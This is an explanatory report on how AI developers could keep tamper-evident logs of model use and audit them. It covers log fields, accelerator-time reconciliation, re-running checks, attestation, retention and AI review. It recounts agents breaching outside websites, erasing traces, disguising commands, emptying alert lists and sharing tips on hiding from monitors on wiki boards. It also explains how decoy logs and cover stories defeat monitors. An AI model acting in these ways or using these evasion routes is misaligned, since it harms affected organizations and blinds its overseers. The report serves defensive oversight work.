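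The agents had fetched pages through public web services that keep records anybody can search. In *Rogue Agents Investigation* (2026), Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues used these records and web archives to reconstruct some of the activity. They found that agents had reached test versions of several organizations' websites and looked for exposed configuration files. As far as they know, the agents obtained only public data from the test sites. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, gives the total as 55 sites between March and 20 September.

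However, some of the agents' methods erased records or made them inaccessible, so Majid and colleagues say public information can't rule out access to sensitive data. Yeni Şafak's headline, *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, goes further than Asymmetric's findings. According to the article, which relays a Financial Times report, the firm couldn't establish whether the agents meant to hide anything or were merely working around the limits of a test. OpenAI said most of the activity involved routine research tasks, and the SEC, whose site was among the 55, said nobody had accessed private information.

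OpenAI couldn't edit the records that these web services and archives happened to keep, though they hadn't promised anyone a complete record. In June, an agent posted a message on a public wiki asking for help with Australian health data. The message, which appears in the report, survives because another site saved a copy before a wiki administrator deleted the original.

Accidental copies show what agents did to other people's websites, but little about why. In Antena 3's *Au acționat ca niște hackeri umani*, Asymmetric co-founder Zainab Ali Majid says that OpenAI has the main access to its agents' reasoning logs, while the affected organizations have some records of their own. If a model runs entirely inside its developer's cloud, as in the night case, there may be no affected website and so no trace for a firm like Asymmetric to find.

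### Auditors, embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Several proposals would give outsiders more regular access. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions.

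Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. At level 2, which they want the most advanced developers to reach soon, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the whole company. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Protecting logs from an administrator with full rights requires roughly that standard, but they consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, technically or organizationally.

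The paper also recommends continuous automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as a model's behavior and configuration. Its executive summary lists many kinds of access, including model internals, records of how a company allocates computing power, governance records and staff interviews, but not a continuous outside copy of usage logs. Monitoring doesn't necessarily create such a copy, because an auditor can watch a live feed without keeping any of it.

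Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to having them in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, as ANI (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*. Goyal and colleagues describe a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. An embedded evaluator who reads logs on the company's machines sees whatever version the administrator leaves there. Sending a hash of those logs to the evaluator's own organization every minute would largely fix this with existing technology.

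On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to four layers of control: internal monitoring, an internal team to check it, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single testing method.

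Under the accord, an auditor assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes no commitment to give anyone a copy of usage logs. An auditor could decide that a trustworthy assessment requires a copy, but the company could refuse without obviously breaking its commitments.

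### Confidentiality and security

Developers resist giving outsiders access because of trade secrets and privacy. Goyal and colleagues take these concerns seriously, noting that people have used even ordinary query access to extract training data, copy a model's abilities and get around its safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* lists seven categories of security risk from outside evaluation, including accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that persists. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) wrote it for the British think tank RUSI with support from Google.

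Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under controlled terms. They suggest letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict nondisclosure agreement, or having AI systems summarize what auditors can't see directly. METR has worked with AI analysts that made errors and took the agents' reasoning at face value, which is a reason for caution about such summaries. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the policy research nonprofit AI Now Institute, told The Indian Express that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose owners also care about intellectual property.

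The objections are strongest against full records. A custodian with years of a developer's usage logs would be an attractive target for spies, and a breach could expose employees who had done nothing wrong. Hurel and colleagues recommend minimizing shared data and limiting how long access lasts, which is hard to reconcile with a copy that has to survive for years. Splitting the key helps because the custodian can store encrypted files for a decade, while anyone who needs to read them gets brief access to only a day's worth.

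Sharing hashes poses little risk to trade secrets, because they reveal practically nothing if the company blinds its entries and sends the hashes on a fixed schedule. Sharing them would also make on-site reading more acceptable to outsiders. If METR had already held hashes of the transcripts, reading the transcripts only in OpenAI's offices would have raised fewer doubts about whether anybody had altered them beforehand. The researchers would still have depended on OpenAI to have kept the transcripts.

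## What a record of frontier-model use must capture

Suppose the AI developer locks its CloudTrail logs in compliance mode, keeps them in an account that the administrator can't access, and sends an outside custodian a hash every minute. If the developer has also turned on data events, an auditor could prove that a machine started at 1:00, read the weights at 1:04 and stopped at 4:00. The auditor still couldn't tell whether the administrator spent those three hours planning a fraud or checking a translation, because the logs don't record prompts or responses.

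### What cloud logs leave out

The same gap exists in Amazon Bedrock, a service that lets AWS customers use AI models without running them on their own machines. When an employee sends a question through Bedrock, CloudTrail records who made the call, when, and to which model. *Exam Room · AI Practitioner*, a study guide from Barking Iguana, explains that CloudTrail doesn't record the text. To keep the full request and response, a customer needs a separate feature, which AWS's *model invocation logging* states is off by default. A company that first looks for the text after an incident may therefore find that nobody kept it.

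The feature leaves gaps even when it is turned on. It covers calls through only one of Bedrock's connection points, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, and it delivers the text only to storage in the same account and region. A company that wants a copy in its archive account has to copy it there itself. Bedrock customers can also apply filters to questions and answers, but CloudTrail records these checks only if the customer has turned on that logging, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*.

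An administrator can delete the settings for Amazon Bedrock's model invocation logging or send the logged text to different storage. CloudTrail records both changes. Elastic's ready-made detection rule, *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified*, advises investigators to confirm that the organization still owns and monitors the destination.

The developer in the night case runs its own model on rented machines, so Bedrock's logging doesn't apply. CloudTrail can record what happens to the machines and files, but not the text of the questions. The developer's serving software loads the weights, passes questions to the model and returns the answers. It has to write the log entry because only it handles the questions as readable text.

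### The fields of an entry

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. A tool call is a model's request to do something other than write text, such as run a command or open a file. An accelerator is a chip, such as a graphics processor, that does most of a model's arithmetic.

| Field | Question it answers | Entry for the night run |
| --- | --- | --- |
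| Person or agent, and whoever delegated the task | Who asked, and on whose authority? | The administrator's login; no delegation |
| Hash of the model weights | Which model answered? | The hash of a guardrail-free model |
| System prompt | What instructions did the model already have? | An instruction to answer everything in full |
| Input | What did the user ask? | A request for a plan to defraud the company |
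| Output | What did the user learn? | The plan |
| Tool calls | What did the model do besides answer? | It read the payroll files |
| Approvals | Who allowed this use, and when? | None |
| Compute used | Does the recorded work match the machine's activity? | Eight accelerators for three hours |
| Run settings | Can an auditor reproduce the answer? | Software version, numerical precision, random seed |

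Each entry has to name every person and agent in the chain of delegation. For example, the OpenAI subagent that emptied the alert lists in October was following the main agent's order. An entry that named only the subagent would leave out both that order and the researcher who started the job.

The record of tool calls should come from the machine that runs them, because an agent can disguise its commands, as some of the OpenAI agents that METR investigated did.

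The serving software should record each prompt before the model starts to respond. If somebody stops the machine partway through, the log will contain a prompt without a response, and an auditor will know which request to investigate.

The hash of the weights identifies one exact file, so the company also needs a register of which hash belongs to which model. Developers often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run, and the quantized file has a different hash from the original. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examined 198 popular downloads of quantized models and found none that an outsider could verify from the published record. A developer can avoid this problem internally by logging each quantization when it happens, with the hashes of both files and the settings used.

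A hash of the weights doesn't capture everything that affects a model's behavior. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, warn that an attacker could swap the system prompt for one containing a phrase that triggers hidden behavior, without changing the weights or their hash. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) lists other details that a register must specify, including the version of the serving software, the rule for choosing each word, and the tokenizer, which splits text into the word fragments (tokens) that a model reads and writes.

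### Logged interfaces and weight fingerprints

The fields above resemble what Forethought wants developers to share with trusted outsiders: who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much compute. It also recommends limiting guardrail-free models to logged interfaces and reviewing the logs afterwards alongside each user's role and duties. The role matters because legitimate work can look like misuse. For example, an engineer looking for a security flaw to fix would ask the model the same questions as a hacker. Some misuse also becomes apparent only over many sessions.

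Forethought acknowledges that a later review does little good unless the misuser needs many harmful answers. A reviewer would probably have several chances to notice three hours of planning, but a single answer could cause harm before anyone read it.

To cover models that staff fine-tune themselves, Forethought suggests logging all fine-tuning or automatically testing every model afterwards, though it concedes that someone could design the fine-tuning to pass the tests. Developers could also make guardrail-free models only for particular evaluations and delete each one when the evaluation ends. Forethought adds that companies may resist this logging because a court could demand the logs and use them as evidence against the company.

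Banerjee and Aarne mainly worry that someone could secretly alter a model that many people use. They recommend periodically checking that the models a company serves match reference hashes, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. Several people should have to authorize a new model, and someone independent should confirm that it matches the approved version. The log should record who approved the model, what tests it passed and how it is supposed to behave.

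Banerjee and Aarne's periodic check could use the hash that Forethought would save after training as its point of comparison. But a periodic check can easily miss a short run. If the company checked every machine once a day at a random time, it would have a 12.5% chance of catching a model that ran for only three hours. The serving software should therefore record the hash each time it loads a model. An administrator who can replace that software could still make it report the hash of an approved model, which is why the hardware channel matters.

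While a model is in training, its weights change constantly, so there is no stable hash to check. Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving a snapshot at every training step that includes the weights before and after, the data used and the random seeds, but they expect storage to be a major bottleneck. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, so saving the weights alone at each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes.

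Developers have started to treat internal misuse as their own problem. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing dangerous use of its models "within Anthropic itself" as a goal. Outsiders can't tell from that goal which uses the company's logs cover.

### Use that bypasses the interface

A logged interface records only the use that passes through it. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough accelerators can run the model on another machine, using software that keeps no log. A fine-tuned copy may never be added to the register, especially if a researcher makes it for a short experiment.

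Models also act during training and evaluation runs, when no employee is typing questions. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, the model produces huge numbers of answers and may use tools. The July attack on Hugging Face came from agents in an evaluation. A company that logs only its employees' chat interface would have no record of this activity.

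Each of these routes leaves traces in some other record, which an auditor can compare with the log of model use.

| Route | Record to compare | Sign of unlogged use | What the comparison can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights loaded on another machine | Access to the weight files | A read with no matching session in the usage log | A copy that somebody made before the company recorded reads |
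| Fine-tuned copy | Accelerator time | A job that used accelerators but registered no model | A job too small to stand out |
| Agents inside training and evaluation runs | Network traffic | Connections from a run that should be isolated | Harmful work that needs no outside connection |

Copying a model's weights is fairly conspicuous because the files are so large. Moving 2 terabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes at full speed. Questions and answers are tiny by comparison, so someone monitoring network traffic would notice the theft of a model much more readily than a conversation with one.

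A company that monitors its agents may not know how much of their activity it covers. METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026 and found several gaps, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. They estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models was eligible for monitoring.

### Comparing accelerator time with the log

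Accelerator time is the broadest of these records, because every use of a model requires it. The company can add up the time in its usage log and compare the total with chip readings, electricity meter readings or the cloud bill.

Take a developer with 100,000 accelerators, all busy for a full day. Together they work 2.4 million hours. The figures below are invented.

| Activity | Accelerator-hours |
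| --- | --- |
| Training | 1,500,000 |
| Answers to customers | 600,000 |
| Employees' use of models | 200,000 |
| Evaluations | 85,000 |
| **Total in the logs** | **2,385,000** |
| **Total on the meters** | **2,400,000** |

The logs are 15,000 accelerator-hours short of the meter reading, equivalent to 625 accelerators running all day. But if the meters have a 1% error, the true total could differ from the reading by 24,000 accelerator-hours, so the auditor can't conclude that any use is missing from the logs. Up to 1,000 accelerators could therefore run all day undetected. If each produced 1,000 tokens a second, together they would produce about 86 billion tokens a day.

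The night run is too small to show up in this comparison, because eight accelerators working for three hours use 24 accelerator-hours, a thousandth of the measurement error.

Comparing each machine separately works much better. A 1% error over a day is about 14 minutes for one machine, so a machine that ran for three hours with nothing in the usage log would stand out. The administrator would have to write a false entry to explain those hours, and the auditor could then check that entry.

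Averaging the results over a longer period helps if the hidden use is steady and the measurement errors are random. Over 30 days, the random error falls by a factor of √30, or about 5.5, so hidden use above roughly 180 accelerators would start to show. Averaging doesn't help if a meter always reads 1% low, or if the misuse lasts one night.

Accelerator time also doesn't show what the accelerators were doing. An hour logged as training could have been spent answering the administrator's questions, particularly in reinforcement learning, where the model normally answers questions as part of training.

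Outsiders currently have little information of this kind to check. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report how much of their internal inference runs on the models they use for sensitive work, such as AI research or maintaining their own infrastructure. Developers would measure this in arithmetic operations, accelerator-hours or tokens, averaged over a month. They would also report roughly how many employees have access to these models, how senior they are, and how long the models typically work without human direction.

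Charnock and colleagues want outsiders to notice large shifts toward internal use. A monthly average could reveal such a shift, but it would hide almost anything that lasted three hours. They acknowledge that competitors could learn about a developer's research plans even from the average, or be encouraged to speed up their own work. They suggest publishing summaries and giving auditors and regulators the details in confidence. An auditor with the figures for each machine could make the more useful comparison.

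### Re-running logged entries

Suppose the administrator writes a false entry claiming that an approved model answered questions about tax law all night. An auditor with a trusted copy of that model can give it the logged questions and check whether it produces the logged answers.

The same model often gives different answers to the same question, even when it is set to always choose the most likely token. Computers round off numbers as they calculate, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the machine is handling. A tiny difference can change one token, and then everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input produced 80 different outputs.

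*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing the model's internal calculations instead of its words. At every 32nd token, the serving software takes the 128 largest numbers in the model's last internal layer, because rounding affects the largest numbers least. Storing each number with its position would take 6 bytes per number, so TOPLOC instead stores the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, at 2 bytes each. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full set of numbers.

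The auditor feeds the logged question and answer through the trusted model, recalculates the 128 numbers and compares them with the fingerprint. The check fails if more than 38 of the numbers differ in exponent (roughly, order of magnitude) or if the remaining digits differ too much. In tests without tampering, run on different chips and software, at most 28 exponents differed. When Ong and colleagues added a short system prompt telling the model to praise tacos, at least 67 did.

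TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, which covered changes of model, prompt and numerical precision. Ong and colleagues warn that slight fine-tuning and minor prompt changes are much harder to detect. This limitation is serious here because a small amount of fine-tuning could remove a model's guardrails, and they didn't test a model altered in that way.

Checking an answer is much quicker than writing it, because a model writes one token at a time but an auditor can process the finished text all at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that checks with TOPLOC can be up to 100 times faster than generation. The paper describes a model trained partly on computers belonging to untrusted participants. The project used TOPLOC to check random samples of their work and penalized participants when it was invalid. They didn't know which answers would be checked, so they had a reason to be honest about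 all of them.

DiFR's main method needs no fingerprint, but the log has to include the random seed. When a model is about to write a token, it gives every possible token a score. The software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

total_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

Here ℓ_i is the model's score for token i, g_i is the noise, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness to allow. The noise comes from the seed, so an auditor with the same seed gets the same noise. The auditor calculates the totals and measures how far the logged token falls short of the winner:

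δ = highest total − total of the logged token

Suppose the auditor's totals are 4.5 for "reject", 4.4 for "approve" and 1.5 for "banana". If the logged word is "reject", δ is 0. If it is "approve", δ is 0.1, which rounding might explain. If it is "banana", δ is 3, and the logged model almost certainly didn't produce that word. The auditor averages δ over many tokens before reaching a conclusion.

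In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when both sides used the right settings. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. In the largest of the three models tested, the basic method couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest answers came from a mixture of chips, but it could when the auditor's hardware matched the original. The log should therefore also record the type of chip.

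If a model without guardrails answers a harmful question, its answer might be easier to detect than these figures suggest. An approved model would probably have begun with a refusal, so the first few logged tokens should have large values of δ. Karvonen and colleagues' main tests didn't include this case, and the largest model tested had about 30 billion weights, so it is uncertain how well the method works on frontier models.

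Another version of DiFR compares compressed internal calculations, as TOPLOC does, and can detect 4-bit compression from only two tokens. But Karvonen and colleagues point out that fingerprints of this kind don't prove that the model wrote the text. Somebody could write any answer and run it through the approved model to get a matching fingerprint. A known seed makes this much harder because the logged words must also be the ones the model would generate with that seed.

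Neither method can expose a decoy log. The administrator could put harmless questions to the approved model, log its real answers with the correct seeds, and leave out the conversation with a model that has no guardrails. Every logged entry would pass, so to find the missing conversation, the auditor would have to notice that the machine ran longer than the logged answers required, or that it read a second set of weights.

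Re-running can also help detect some thefts, because an insider has little room to hide stolen data in a model's answers if the seed determines nearly every word. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses inference checks to detect the theft of model weights.

### Making the answers repeatable

If a model always gave exactly the same answer under the same conditions, the auditor wouldn't need thresholds or averages. Any difference would mean that the entry was wrong or that the conditions had changed.

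*EigenAI* (2026) controls the sources of variation so that honest machines produce bit-identical output, and a checker only has to test whether two outputs are equal. The control has to be complete, because if honest machines' outputs could differ by even one bit, the checker could not tell whether a mismatch came from dishonesty.

*LLM-42* (2026) proposes a way to make a model's output repeatable without slowing down every calculation. The model first writes 32 to 64 tokens in the ordinary way. The software then replays them with a fixed order of calculation and, if a token doesn't match, goes back to that point and continues from the repeatable version. A developer can turn this on for just the requests that need it, such as those to a guardrail-free model.

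### How many entries to check

A large developer may log millions of answers a day, so an auditor can re-run only a sample. If a share p of the entries is false and the auditor checks n random ones, the chance of finding at least one false entry is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| What is wrong with the log | Chance of finding it with 3,000 checks | Chance with 300,000 checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 entry in 1,000 is false | 95% | More than 99.9% |
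| 1 entry in 10,000 is false | 26% | More than 99.9% |
| 1 entry in 1,000,000 is false | 0.3% | 26% |
| An entry is missing | 0% | 0% |

Checking a random sample of entries is a good way to catch a company that routinely falsifies its log, but it will probably miss falsification confined to a single night. If one entry in a million is false, an auditor would need to check about 3 million entries to have a 95% chance of finding a false one. Entries omitted from the log can't appear in a sample of any size.

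The formula assumes the auditor recognizes every false entry in the sample. If the auditor recognizes only some of them, p has to be multiplied by the share recognized. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a provider cheats on 10% of requests and a check on one of those requests detects the cheating only 1% of the time. The effective rate is 0.1%, so the auditor again needs about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of detecting any cheating.

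Guo and colleagues' method suits a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model to save money, since the savings are small unless it does so often. They assume that a dishonest provider has an economic motive and cheats on at least 10% of queries. The administrator in the night case may be interested in only one conversation and doesn't care what it costs.

Tests of a similar method for training records suggest that the formula is realistic. *SciCheck* (2026) divides a training run into segments, re-runs a random few and compares the results with the record. If a tenth of a run's segments are fabricated, the formula predicts at most a 35% chance that the run will pass ten checks. In the tests, between 31% and 49% of such runs passed. The 49% came from one type of model, for which 22 of 45 fabricated runs passed. In 21 of those 22, none of the ten checks landed on a fabricated segment.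 No run passed when half the segments were fabricated.

Karvonen and colleagues report their results at a 1% false-positive rate. At that rate, 3,000 checks of honest entries would produce about 30 false alarms. The auditor should re-run flagged entries on matching hardware, or examine more tokens from the same machine, before accusing anyone.

An auditor looking for a rare event will do better to use the other records to choose which entries to check. If only 40 entries come from machines with unexplained accelerator time or unexpected reads of the weights, the auditor can check all 40. The random sample is still useful because the administrator can't predict which entries it will include, provided someone outside the company picks them after the log's hash has left the administrator's control.

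### Proofs and attested hardware

The methods that re-run the model all require somebody trustworthy to have its weights, which a developer may refuse to give an outsider. With a cryptographic proof, an auditor can check that an answer came from a particular model without seeing the weights. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a blinded hash, and later proves that a model with those weights produced the answer.

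The main obstacle has been the time needed to produce and check proofs. Ong and colleagues estimate that zkLLM, a 2024 system, would take about 23 days to produce the proof for one 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion weights, and that the auditor would need another 18 days to check it.

Newer systems reduce the work. *Seal, Then Sample* divides the model's calculation into chunks and proves only a sample of them, for models of up to 70 billion weights. *Sable* (2026) proves that an answer matches the model's calculation exactly, and its checking program rejects a proof for different weights before doing any heavy computation. IMMACULATE proves only randomly chosen answers and reduces a provider's capacity by less than 1%. Like a successful re-run, a proof shows that one logged answer is genuine but can't show whether the company left other conversations out of the log.

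Hardware attestation checks which software a machine has loaded, rather than checking the machine's answers. The processor hashes the software and signs the hash with a key that the machine's administrator can't extract. An outsider can verify the signature and compare the hash with that of an approved release. If the approved serving software logs every question before answering it, an administrator can't switch off that logging without changing the hash. Apple's Private Cloud Compute already uses this kind of attestation.

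Guo and colleagues report that protected execution adds about 20% overhead on Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator. They also note that only certain Nvidia hardware supports it, and that a company using other chips, such as Google's or Amazon's own, might need an expensive redesign. The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which is awkward if the developer designs its own chips.

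With attestation, if the administrator in the night case ran the model on an attested machine, the approved software would log the conversation. Running it on any other machine would require a copy of the weights, which the administrator could get only if the company stored them where unattested machines could read them. A developer can prevent this by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to machines that pass attestation, as long as the administrator can't change the rule that decides which machines pass. If two outside parties had to approve any change to that rule, full rights in the company's cloud would not be enough to run the model unrecorded, unless the administrator already had an unencrypted copy of the weights.

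## Who reads the record, how long it is kept and what the law requires

An attested machine could give the AI developer a complete record of the night run, but somebody would still have to read it. OpenAI had extensive records of what its AI agents did in 2026, yet it repeatedly discovered serious incidents weeks or months later.

### Incidents that nobody noticed in time

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into the systems behind a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's researchers had asked it to study public spending on medicine as a test of its abilities, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The Australian government said the agent opened non-public files but no individual medical data. OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, 54 days later. It took another 30 days to tell Services Australia,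 the agency responsible, by emailing a public mailbox.

OpenAI was also slow to notice its agents' days-long attack on Hugging Face in July. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the company learned of the attack only after somebody had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

People can also see the evidence and miss its importance. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's governance, writes that as early as May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages on an improvised board but did not understand what the messages meant. The agents were supposed to be working separately on unrelated tasks.

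Independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective found another such board on DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that they traced more than 15,000 edits there to AI agents. Over about two months, OpenAI's agents used the wiki's pages to share tips on cheating, hacking and hiding their behavior from human monitors.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI began a broad review of its models' past activity. It is searching roughly 50 petabytes of data and has notified more than 100 organizations, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (*OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*). OpenAI expected the review to take months.

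The review costs more than $500,000 a day, according to TechCentral.ie's early October article *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*. The article also reports that the review found agents had obtained non-public historical data on bushfires from a New South Wales government website in June. OpenAI blamed the volume of data for the delay in reporting the incident. It says a notification does not necessarily mean an agent compromised a system or took private data.

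If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, the Medicare entries would have disappeared on 18 July, more than three weeks before anyone found them. With a 90-day limit, all of June's entries would have been gone by the end of September, shortly before the bushfire case became public.

### The costs of storing and reading

The table compares the cost of storing 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) with the cost of OpenAI's review. It uses Amazon's long-standing list prices for large volumes in its Northern Virginia region, but OpenAI may pay quite different prices.

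| Item | Rate | Cost for 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary S3 storage | $0.021 per gigabyte a month | $1,050,000 |
| Glacier Deep Archive, Amazon's cheapest storage | $0.00099 per gigabyte a month | $49,500 |
| OpenAI's review | $500,000 a day | $15,000,000 |

The review costs about 14 times as much as ordinary storage and 300 times as much as the archive. A full year in the archive would cost $594,000, not much more than a single day of review. Retrieving everything from the archive could take up to two days and cost about $125,000, but that is a small inconvenience in an investigation that lasts months.

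AI can't read all of this data at that price either. If a model charges $1 to read a million tokens, and a token is about four bytes of text, $500,000 a day pays for reading 2 terabytes a day. Reading 50 petabytes would take 25,000 days, or 68 years. Much of the data may not be text, so this is only a rough estimate. OpenAI therefore has to search selectively. TechCentral.ie reports that the company's AI scans for cases in which models changed websites or gained access to login credentials and programming interfaces. Selective searches can miss kinds of misbehavior that nobody thought to look for.

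Reading a small, risky part of the log is cheap. If the administrator's three-hour conversation with the guardrail-free model came to 100,000 tokens, an AI reviewer could read it for ten cents. A developer could afford to have AI read every session with such a model the same day, and have a person read many of them too.

### Who may search the log

Different people should run the log and review it. Log operators need to keep entries arriving but don't need to read them, and an operator who can't read the entries can't easily tell which ones to discard. Reviewers need to read entries but not change them. They should report to someone outside the administrator's chain of command, such as a board committee, because they may have to investigate the administrator or the administrator's boss.

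An administrator with full rights could grant themselves a reviewer's permissions. The company could prevent this by keeping the reviewers' logins and their copy of the record outside its identity system, for example in a separately run archive.

Reviewers can answer many questions without reading anybody's prompts. In the night case, the first search might show only that an administrator used a model without guardrails for three hours from 1 a.m. with no approval. That would justify opening the text. Opening the text or searching for a named employee should require a stated reason and a second reviewer's consent.

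Company data systems are often built to let many employees analyze the data. OpenAI, for example, describes an internal platform for staff in engineering, product and research that has more than 3,500 users and holds over 600 petabytes of data. Each user may be able to open only a few of its 70,000 datasets, but a developer that put employees' conversations on a platform like this would still need much tighter rules for them than for sales figures.

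The system should log the reviewers' own searches, because a reviewer might look up a colleague out of curiosity or try to identify a journalist's source. If twenty reviewers each make 30 searches a day, this second log grows by 600 entries a day, few enough for an outside auditor to read them all.

The log of reviewers' searches should go straight to the auditor, and the administrator must not see it. If reviewers searched for entries from the early hours of 1 January, an administrator who saw that search could tell that they were suspicious and would have time to prepare an explanation or destroy other evidence.

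A dishonest or careless reviewer may also read the night's entries and report nothing. The board can test for this by arranging a harmless session that looks suspicious and seeing whether anyone reports it.

### AI review

No human team could read millions of conversations a day, so AI has to do most of the reading. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system with three layers. Activation probes first look for patterns in a model's internal calculations. Reviewer models then examine the model's reasoning and tool use. Finally, investigative agents can read the whole transcript and decide whether a person needs to intervene. OpenAI applies the system to all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of its frontier models, and to internal use of Codex.

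OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying its records of the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the monitor raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI already knew what that attack looked like, so the test is weak evidence that the monitor would catch unfamiliar ones. An incident in September is stronger evidence. A model in training reached the live internet through a misconfigured DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later.

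METR and Redwood had trouble with AI review when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. They used AI models similar to those involved in the incident because they had more than 1,000 very long transcripts and six days to review them. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed this analysis, which he called "very credulous", according to The Indian Express. The agents' code words, such as "ResetNexus", also confused the AI reviewers. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, said that no single AI could read all the data, so each might form a wrong impression from its part and pass it on to the researchers.

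A log of model use contains the suspects' own explanations, so credulity is a serious flaw in a reviewer. An administrator could begin a conversation with the model by falsely claiming to be running an authorized security exercise. The log would record the claim accurately, and an AI reviewer might believe it. To reduce this risk, a developer can first show the reviewer only what happened, such as which model ran, which files it opened and which commands it used. The reviewer gives a verdict on those facts before it sees anyone's explanation. If the explanation mentions an approval, the reviewer should check the register for it.

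False alarms limit how much people can check. At a company with a million sessions a day, one of which is misuse, a monitor that catches 99% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent sessions will raise about 1,000 false alarms for that one real case. A second AI reviewer that dismisses 99% of the false alarms would leave about ten for people to examine. But if the same cover story fools both reviewers, the second will dismiss the real case as well. Models from different developers might make less similar mistakes.

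Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, recommend that developers report what share of known bad behavior an AI monitor catches and how often it raises a false alarm. The tests should include false explanations, since a monitor that detects an undisguised theft may still miss one that comes with a plausible excuse.

### Reasons not to keep everything

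Privacy is a better reason to delete logs than storage costs. Employees may ask a model about an illness, a debt or a difficult manager. An employee who suspects misconduct might ask how to report it, and a complete log could reveal that plan to the executives involved. Customers also confide in models, and OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) states that the company uses automated tools and human reviewers to monitor activity on its services.

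Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires, and people can in many cases demand that it erase their data. There are exceptions, such as when another law requires the company to keep the data or the company needs it for a legal claim. A ten-year lock in compliance mode could therefore prevent a company from deleting data that it is legally required to erase.

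A lawsuit can require a company to keep records. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The order covered new conversations until late September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

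A company may therefore want to delete logs before any dispute begins, because a court can't demand records that no longer exist. Deleting logs becomes risky once a lawsuit is likely. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists failing to keep records under a legal hold (an instruction to preserve evidence) as an example of misconduct. But nobody would issue a legal hold for the night run until somebody suspected it had happened.

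Thieves would also value the archive, because it would contain unreleased plans, private conversations and any dangerous answers that models without guardrails had given. The threat can come from inside. According to The Indian Express, the rogue agents in the Hugging Face incident obtained secret keys and credentials at OpenAI and exposed some of the company's internal data to the public internet.

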